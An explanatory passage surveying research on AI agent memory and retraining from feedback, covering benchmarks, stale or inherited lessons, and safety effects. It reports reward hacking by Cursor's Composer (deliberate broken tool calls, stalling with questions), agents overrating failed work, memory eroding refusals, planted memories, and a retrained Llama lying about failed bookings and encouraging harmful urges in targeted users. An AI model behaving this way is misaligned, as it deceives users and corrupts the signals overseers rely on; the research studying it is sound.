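An agent that completes 95% of its tasks may have learned nothing from any of them. To measure what memory adds, a researcher has to compare the agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped before every task. The tasks should include familiar ones with new details, which test whether the agent remembers, and unfamiliar ones, which test whether its lessons apply more widely. If *U*₀ is the average cost of a task for the wiped agent and *U* is the cost with memory, the share saved is

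*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

If the agent spends $4 per task with its memory wiped and $3 with its memory intact, memory saves 25%. A negative result means the agent would spend less without its memory.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds a benchmark around this comparison using ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. An agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, with other puzzles in between and a new grid every time, so it can't reuse an old answer. It can ask for up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each example or wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and a failure uses all 16. An agent that solves a puzzle after two examples and two wrong answers has used 4/16, or 25%, of its budget.

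After 200 rounds, the researchers froze the agent's memory and gave it 100 new grids for the same 25 puzzles, then 100 puzzles that it had never seen. These are the savings for the model GLM-5.3 Flash, each measured against the same set-up without memory:

| What the agent had | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| An agent program called prime-agent, as its makers ship it | 25% | 0% |
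| Automatic replay of the worked examples it had already bought | 44% | −2% |
| prime-agent, with instructions to write, test and reuse a program for each puzzle | 74% | 7% |
| A system that stores and reruns such programs automatically | 81% | 5% |

None of the figures for new puzzles differs measurably from zero. The 25% saving is an average over three runs, and the main results table gives 12%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. By either figure, the agent's own notes saved less than keeping the examples and showing them again.

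The agent had stored a rule in words for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six entries at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The agent therefore saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns (26%).

With another model, GPT-6 Luna, memory failed at other steps. In prime-agent, a note lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global, which it never did. A second program, hermes-agent, loaded its notes every time, but they contained only general advice. A third, openclaw, never moved anything into long-term memory. When the researchers told Luna to save anything that might help, only prime-agent improved measurably, saving 42%. Detailed instructions to write and reuse programs raised the savings to 62–72% in all three.

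The models could therefore use a memory well, but needed someone to tell them what to store. Anthropic found that strong models needed little guidance, while Lenton and colleagues found that a good deal of guidance helped. The two studies used different tasks and models, and most of the Continual-ARC runs used fairly small models. The Continual-ARC agents also never saw the correct grid after a failure, whereas Claude always learned the right answer to a database question.

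Changing the model's weights was the only method that clearly helped with new puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained to imitate GLM's responses, saved 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones. Part of this gain came from learning to operate prime-agent, which the untrained model did badly. The method also needs a stronger model as a teacher.

Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems but did not build any of the three in the study. One of prime-agent's features for storing skills did not load during the tests, which may have worsened its results. Lessons might also apply more widely in office work than in abstract puzzles, because one program's date fields have a lot in common with another's.

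### Whether agents follow their lessons

Even if the right lesson reaches the agent, it may have no effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this by damaging what agents read from memory and checking whether the agents did worse. They removed the content of past trajectories, shuffled the steps, or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also removed lessons, distorted key details in them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

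When agents had both trajectories and lessons, as in ExpeL, removing or replacing the trajectories lowered their success rate on most tasks. Damaging the lessons usually made little difference. On questions that depended mainly on factual knowledge, however, the two kinds of damage had similar effects.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents simply preferred trajectories when they had a choice by using ReasoningBank, which provides only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but distorted lessons, irrelevant ones and even strings of symbols worked about as well as the real ones. Since meaningless text also helped, much of the benefit must have come from something other than the advice, possibly just from having a block of text under a heading about past experience.

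The pattern held for Qwen3 models of six sizes, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations: many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models give more weight to the current situation than to retrieved text, and the models' existing knowledge is enough for some tasks.

Nakayashiki's experiment seems to contradict this, since some models followed their own lessons closely enough to choose a worse tool. But those lessons concerned a choice between two named tools, so the models could apply them directly. The programs in Continual-ARC were even more specific, because the agent could run them instead of interpreting them. Specific lessons may therefore have more influence, whether helpful or harmful, though neither Zhao and colleagues nor Nakayashiki tested this directly.

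A program can also be too specific. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined an agent that kept scripts and notes while playing a series of puzzle games, and found that outdated ones made it play worse. The one repair that worked was to remove a value from the script and make the agent supply it each time. A script that checks sales reports could likewise take the shop's time zone as an input instead of always using Chicago's.

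### Several runs and more than one order

Ye and colleagues retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. They used WebArena, VisualWebArena, whose tasks require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA, which involves customer-management software. They ran each experiment three times and shuffled the order of the tasks. An agent without memory treats every task separately, so its WebArena score serves as the baseline for both the original and shuffled orders.

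| Method | WebArena, usual order | WebArena, one shuffled order | VisualWebArena, usual order | SCUBA, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

Without memory, the newer model scored about the same as the best earlier result with ReasoningBank. Adding memory to the newer model helped little, and ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

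When the tasks were shuffled, both systems did worse than an agent with no memory. The usual order runs roughly from easy tasks to hard ones. In some parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of those after the first 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can build up sound lessons before it needs them, but customers' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty.

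Memory also made results less predictable. The spread between repeated runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A chance result early on changes which lessons the agent writes, and those lessons affect later tasks. A developer who ran the test only once could easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

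Ye and colleagues gave the system the true result of every task when it wrote its lessons, so poor feedback does not explain these results. They read the lessons and found that many did not fit the setting. For example, some were to use a programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser, and others were to ask the user for confirmation when no user was there to reply.

The researchers then gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, the website's error messages and a list of advice to avoid. In the shuffled order shown above, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% scored without memory. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and Anthropic's results suggest that stronger models write better notes, so current models may not have the same losses.

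### When a lesson pays for itself

A fair comparison also has to count what the memory costs. Continual-ARC charges for worked examples and wrong answers, but not for the computation that goes into writing notes and reading them. Suppose a lesson costs *w* to write and check, and reading memory adds *h* to every later task. If the right lesson reaches the agent with probability *r* and then saves *g*, the net benefit over *n* relevant tasks is

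*n*(*rg* − *h*) − *w*

Suppose the lesson about searching for code that reads a field costs $0.50 to write and saves $0.40 each time the agent sees and uses it, while reading memory adds $0.02 per task. With perfect retrieval, the lesson pays for itself by the second relevant task. If the agent retrieves it only 26% of the time, as in prime-agent, it takes six relevant tasks. If the agent never again changes a field that other code reads, the lesson is a small but permanent loss.

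Memory can also make an agent perform worse when the facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent without memory scored 0.31.

A company could run the comparison on its own work by sending a random tenth of tasks to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. It would track the cost of each task, how often people had to step in, and how many changes needed a later fix. The assignment should be random because giving the empty copy only simple jobs would make the memory look worse than it is. The trial should also run long enough for late complaints to arrive, since an agent whose memory is full of lessons about passing tests could look better for weeks before customers noticed problems.

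## How stored lessons entrench mistakes

An agent that follows a wrong lesson can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose the coding agent reviews its change to the sales software before the Chicago customer complains. The tests passed and a colleague merged the change, so the agent records that the way to change a field's format is to edit the files that write the field and then run the tests. On its next task, it follows this method without searching for other code that reads the field, and the tests pass again. A model that reviews both runs will find two apparent successes and will probably recommend the method with more confidence. If someone later deletes the first lesson, the record of the second run will still show an agent skipping the search and succeeding.

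Wang and colleagues, who compared Reflexion with ReAct in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for cases where an agent derives a mistake again from runs that a bad lesson influenced. An agent can also repeat a mistake just by rereading the bad lesson, but deleting the lesson would stop that.

### The loop step by step

After each task, the agent adds the task, its trajectory and the outcome to a trajectory memory, *M*. A separate store, *S*, holds lessons. To write a new lesson, a model reads a set of records, *H*, from *M*. A bad lesson can therefore return by this route:

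old lesson in *S* → trajectory in *M* → records *H* → new lesson in *S*

Wang and colleagues split the probability of this happening in one round of lesson-writing into three parts:

- *q* is the probability that at least one record in *H* comes from a run in which the agent had a bad lesson in its context.
- *α* is the probability that the new lesson is also bad, given such a record.
- *η* is the probability that the system then stores the new lesson.

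The probability of all three together is *qαη*. If *q* is 0.5, *α* is 0.4 and *η* is 0.5, each round has a 10% chance of storing a bad lesson by this route. If the rounds are also independent, the chance of storing at least one such lesson in 20 rounds is 88%. Halving all three probabilities would cut the chance to 1.25% per round and 22% over 20 rounds.

The formula does not prove that errors accumulate. A model might write just as many bad lessons from clean records, and later maintenance might remove the bad lessons.

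### Storing runs, lessons or both

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the trajectories and outcomes but not the lessons. In their method, Anti-Persistence, a program checks what worked on similar past tasks, then chooses one of four ways to use the records. It can show the agent old trajectories unchanged, or it can have a model extract useful actions from successes, write a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. The program discards this guidance after the agent has used it for one task.

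They compared this temporary guidance with three kinds of permanent memory, using the same models and benchmarks as in their test of Reflexion. These are the success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of practice, averaged over three runs:

| Model and benchmark | Stored trajectories | Stored lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
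| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
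| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

With Gemma, storing both kinds of memory did better than temporary guidance on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion did better than temporary guidance on ALFWorld (98.0%). Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Stored lessons did help, despite the paper's title. Agents that stored only lessons beat ReAct, which has no memory, in all nine settings, by an average of about 8 points. But the lessons were usually less useful than the trajectories they came from, and adding them to the trajectories lowered success in seven settings. The worst case was Llama on ScienceWorld, where the agent with both kinds of memory averaged barely more than one model call per task, so it must often have given up almost immediately. Wang and colleagues did not establish why.

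Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its records, so the table does not isolate the effect of discarding guidance. In a second experiment, which comes closer to isolating it, the program wrote guidance in the same way but kept it for later tasks. Success rates fell in all four settings tested. Llama's fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop.

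Discarding all stored lessons also means losing the good ones. In a test on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen succeeded on 23% without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no lessons, Qwen completed about five more tasks with correct lessons and about one fewer with wrong ones.

When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, had to approve each lesson before it was stored, lesson memory's success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

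### How strong the evidence for the loop is

Wang and colleagues' only evidence that errors in stored lessons carry over into new ones comes from an audit of old runs. They labelled a lesson as bad if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. They then traced each new lesson to its "parents", the lessons in the agent's context during the runs that produced it. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more often bad if at least one parent was bad. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

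Task difficulty could explain this pattern, because a good lesson about hard tasks would look bad by this measure, and so would later lessons about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues do not report how many lessons were in each group, and they did not check the totals against detailed logs. They describe the result as consistent with the loop, not as proof of it. A better test would be to plant a known error in an agent's memory, delete it after several tasks, and count how often it appears in new lessons, compared with the lessons of an agent that never had the error.

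### Agents that overrate their own work

The loop is harder to break if the agent thinks its failures were successes. At work, an agent often has to grade its own runs, because nobody tells it the right answer. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measure how far such a grade is from the truth:

*b* = *r* − *U*

Here *r* is the agent's grade for its own run, and *U* is the true result, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. They use the term "Echo Gap" when wrong records get inflated grades and the agent reuses the records with the most inflated grades most often.

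On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. Haiku's rate was evidently higher in a set of 300 of its records used for later tests. It had marked 144 of those answers as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were correct.

Asadolahi and colleagues then studied an agent that answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. It saw four similar past attempts each time, along with its own grades for them. They modelled its error rate as

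*e* = *e*₀ + *κp*

where *p* is the share of trusted records that are wrong, *e*₀ is the error rate with a clean memory, and *κ* measures how much wrong records hurt. If the agent approves wrong answers with probability *ℓ* and right ones with probability *s*, the share of newly trusted records that are wrong is

*eℓ* / (*eℓ* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

Their estimates were *e*₀ = 0.32, *κ* = 0.38, *ℓ* = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. With a clean memory, 28% of the first trusted records would be wrong. Those records would raise the error rate to 43%, so 39% of the next batch of trusted records would be wrong. The share of wrong records would eventually settle at 45%. The actual share was 42%.

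The match is encouraging, but the researchers estimated the numbers from the same runs they used to check the prediction. The estimate of *κ* may also be too high, because an awkward database produces both wrong records and wrong new answers. The link between the two held at each of three difficulty levels, which makes an overestimate less likely but does not rule it out.

### Correcting inflated grades

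Checking the answers against evidence improved the grades far more than having a stronger model regrade them. On the 300 factual records, the original grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation only to 0.32, and averaging the verdicts of three models raised it to 0.27. The models tended to overrate the same answers that Haiku had overrated. A checker that looked up evidence for each answer raised the correlation to 0.81. It lowered 123 of the 129 undeserved favourable grades and none of the 15 deserved ones.

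For database queries, the researchers used simpler checks that don't require the right answer. Their method, LUCID, lowers a record's grade in three situations:

- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when repeated.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or other value that is not in the question, which can happen when the agent copies from an old query.

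These checks missed many wrong records, but about 90% of the records they flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all records. Missing some wrong records is acceptable because the checks still help whenever the share of flags that are correct exceeds *h* / (*g* + *h*), where *g* is the benefit of lowering a wrong record's grade and *h* is the harm of lowering a right one's. If *g* and *h* are equal, more than half of the flags must be correct.

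Averaged over two task orders, the agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with a memory that used its own grades and 56.9% when those grades were corrected. Correcting the grades added 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other. The uncorrected memory was slightly better than none even though over 40% of its trusted records were wrong.

### Copying past runs

Storing trajectories instead of lessons does not remove the problem, because agents also copy trajectories. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored output was right, but it also carries errors into new tasks.

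They tested four rules for adding records to memory, mostly with GPT-4o mini. One agent queried health records, one planned a car's route, and one identified attacks on a network.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
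| Add runs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to memory was worse than adding none. To see whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the old outputs shown to the driving agent with correct ones. Performance improved, and under the two looser rules the improvement grew over time, as it would if errors were spreading from run to run. This is more direct evidence than the audit by Wang and colleagues, because Xiong's team changed the records and measured the effect, but it concerns copied trajectories, not rewritten lessons.

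Whether deleting records with a poor history helps an agent depends on how accurately its results are graded. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. When they graded the results against correct answers, the deletions improved all three agents, raising the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model graded the results, the same rule lowered the driving agent's score from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network agent's from 60.7% to 53.1%.

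### Notes that go out of date

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong a month later. If the company moves its sales data to a new system, a note about the old tables will still match every search for sales data. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such changes by switching which tool worked, without telling the agent. After a complete switch, the success rate was 21.0% with a memory that only added notes, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that withdrew contradicted notes.

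These are probably the figures Bronsdon cites, but in that test a fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools. The result therefore shows what happens when a program follows its notes mechanically.

Their method files each note under a key, such as the type of task and data, so that a program can spot contradictions. It estimates each note's reliability with the formula used earlier for tools, (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and withdraws the note if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A note with 180 straight successes would need more than 400 failures to fall that far, so the method also withdraws a note if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three results.

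This second rule reacts quickly but is sensitive to luck. With three recent results, two failures are enough to trigger it. A tool that works 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing at least twice in three runs.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58% right when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89% when the memory withdrew old versions. Overwriting each old fact also gave 89%. On questions that required combining several facts, the withdrawal method scored only 4%. That method also needs each entry to have a clear key, and a general lesson such as "search before changing a field" may not have one.

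In tests of language models that use tools, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found statistically clear harm from stale records in only one of the memory designs it compared. Updating the notes did not ensure that the agent used them. In 55 episodes on the hardest tasks, the agent had the latest correct value available, but it acted on that value in only 30 of them.

### Planted memories

Outsiders can also plant false experiences in an agent's memory. An agent that reads websites, emails or support tickets may turn a stranger's text into a note, which can influence its work long afterward. Reviews that draw on customers' complaints have the same weakness, since a complaint may be false. A company can reduce the risk by recording where each note came from and restricting which sources can change a shared memory.

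### Refusing less after more experience

An agent's memory can make it less safe even if every lesson is accurate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

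They also tested for reward hacking, or scoring well on a measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. They wrote 40 sets of past experiences from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one set, a medical agent had earned it by reassuring people, and the next patient had been shot. Given these memories, seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that harmed the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the experiences by hand, the test shows what misleading memories can do, but not how often they develop.

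In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that a single outcome can be enough to make an agent less safe.

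In a later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only harmless experience. They gave seven models memories from Agent Workflow Memory and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and request set. They repeated the test with ReasoningBank and used a better control, extra instructions of the same length as the lessons, to check whether longer prompts caused the rise. The table shows how often web agents carried out harmful requests.

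| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The researchers read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the stored experience described how to complete tasks, so it encouraged the agent to act and gave no examples of declining. The agent had also become more competent. In household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from the memory and could now carry out actions it had previously bungled.

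Filtering out harmful lessons would not solve this, because the lessons were harmless. Adding examples of refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist this effect better.

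### Matching countermeasures to faults

Each countermeasure deals with a particular fault and leaves others in place:

| Fault | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A lesson misrepresents the run behind it | Keep the raw logs, so that a reviewer can check the lesson or write a new one | Mistakes in the runs themselves |
| The agent overrates its own work | Use evidence independent of the agent, such as outside tests, searches or complaints | Faults that this evidence does not cover |
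| A note becomes outdated | Give it an expiry date, or withdraw it when its subject changes | Notes that go wrong before they expire |
| A deleted lesson returns through later ones | Delete or recheck everything derived from it | Copies whose origin nobody recorded |
| Memory suddenly gets worse, or an outsider plants a note | Roll back to an earlier version | The effects of actions already taken |

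Raw logs also make offline review possible, as when Claude found its false note about Mount Moon by reading its transcript. But the logs are biased evidence if a wrong lesson influenced the runs they record.

A fixed expiry date is simple, but it removes sound notes along with outdated ones. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a more precise method for coding agents, which links each note to the code used to verify it and withdraws the note when that code changes. For example, a note that the month-end report assumes local time would lapse as soon as an engineer rewrote the report's code.

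Deleting a lesson and everything derived from it requires a record of which lessons the agent read before each run. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking such dependencies while preserving the history. However, the list of derived lessons grows quickly. Suppose an agent reads 5 of its 100 lessons, chosen at random, before each run, and writes each new lesson from 5 runs. About 23% of new lessons would then derive directly from any given old lesson, before counting later generations. Most of those new lessons would probably be sound, so rechecking them would make more sense than deleting them all.

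The memory designed by Zhou and colleagues allows limited rollback, because it archives withdrawn notes and can restore them. A company could also save copies of the whole memory and run the same safety tests on each one. In the refund simulation, restoring the copy from round 50 would have removed the harmful rule, along with ten rounds of other lessons. It would not have recovered the refunds the agent had already paid.

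## Retraining a deployed model on the outcomes of its own actions

A developer can use the outcomes of past runs to retrain the model instead of storing lessons in memory. Retraining changes the model's behaviour for every user. Developers usually do this when they prepare a new version, often months after the last one, but the code-editor company Cursor can do it several times a day.

### One cycle at Cursor

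Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score, or reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company derives some of those rewards from its customers' everyday work. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to its users.
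2. The editor records how users respond to the model's work.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. A training program calculates how to adjust the weights and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the next cycle begins.

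The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version of the model that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions, which makes the signal easy to read. Composer's signal is less direct. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output, but he would not describe the rewards in detail.

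Customers' responses only refine a model that is already good. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company started with an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and the user has to deal with the result if it goes wrong.

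### What the gains measure

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With real-time training, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the margins of error or the original rates. If the percentages are relative and 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% would do so afterward.

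This gain is modest but worthwhile for a product with so many users. However, the measures probably overlap with the rewards, since Cursor bases part of the reward on the model's edits. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the training worked as Cursor designed it to than that the code improved.

The change that broke the sales report would have counted as a success on both measures. The developer had no reason to complain during the session, and the edit stayed in place because the engineer repaired only the report. The complaint took three weeks to arrive, while Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour.

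Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Longer tasks also make it harder to work out which action deserves the credit or blame. Cursor notes that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, so for Composer 2.5 it added a way to correct a single step. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then calculates what the model would have chosen with the hint, and trains the model towards that choice for that step only.

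### Two reward hacks

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

To see why this pays, suppose that a good result earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, its average reward for an honest attempt is

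*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Whenever *p* is below 0.5, this is negative and a broken call scores better. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call then earns −1, which is lower than the expected score of any attempt with some chance of success.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking another question a worse choice than editing. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the rewards.

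While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's engineers added rewards to correct these habits as they appeared.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to scoring. But they argue it is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object if the model cheats. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report", whereas in a simulation the model would just get a higher score.

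The argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Their examples offer it little support. Cursor caught the excess clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention user complaints in either case. A user who receives a question can't tell that the model would have made the edit a week earlier, because only someone who sees thousands of sessions can notice that the rate of questions has changed.

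Users also can't object to a failure they can't see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models working as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each day, an agent served 30 simulated customers, who saw the conversation but not the company's database. Each night, a program trained the agent on the conversations that appeared to have gone well. One condition selected these conversations by checking the database. The other used a separate model that read how the customer had ended the conversation.

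The table gives the results for the larger agent, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The last three columns show the share of test tasks it completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

| How the program chose what to learn from | Chosen conversations that had really succeeded | Airline | Shop | Telecoms (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the database | 100% | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
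| Customer's reaction | 20% | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The separate model correctly judged the customers' thanks to be sincere, but they were thanking the agent for tasks it had failed, and the agent then learned to repeat those failures. The difference on airline tasks is clear. Training on correct outcomes also lowered the other two scores, though the decline in the shop score is within the noise. The experiment had no untrained agent for comparison.

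In a second set of experiments, a smaller agent bought products for simulated shoppers who knew whether the purchase was right. Learning from reactions worked better here, but polite replies still caused problems. When the agent bought nothing, one shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The model that scored reactions rated this a complete success. After training on one to three such replies on the first night, three of the five agents had almost stopped buying anything by the next day.

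Kongsilp then rebuilt the reader so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five agents now scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of what they learned came from failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

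Letting the agent judge its own work did not solve the problem. Agents that did so averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two weeks. Five others judged themselves but could also read the shopper's words. They averaged 5 after a year, below their starting level.

These were tiny models with simulated users, and in the shop they learned little except to complete a purchase. Composer is far more capable, and programmers can read its edits and run the code, so they see much more than the airline's customers did. Cursor also measures whether edits persist, which depends on what users do, and courtesy affects that less than what they write. Kongsilp recommends moving towards signals of this kind, such as returns and cancellations, which can also reveal problems that the user missed at first. The evidence supports a narrower version of Cursor's argument, that real users expose the reward hacks that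 they can recognise and that get in their way.

### Learning to manipulate the people who give the rewards

A model retrained on user feedback can learn to hide its failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried yet, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

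In another setting, users described harmful urges to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. During training, it learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation. It then encouraged their urges and gave the other users appropriate advice. A company that looked at average ratings would have seen an improvement.

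The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each training round. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful.

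Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour continued. Williams and colleagues conclude that someone should inspect the model's responses to the kinds of conversation it trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

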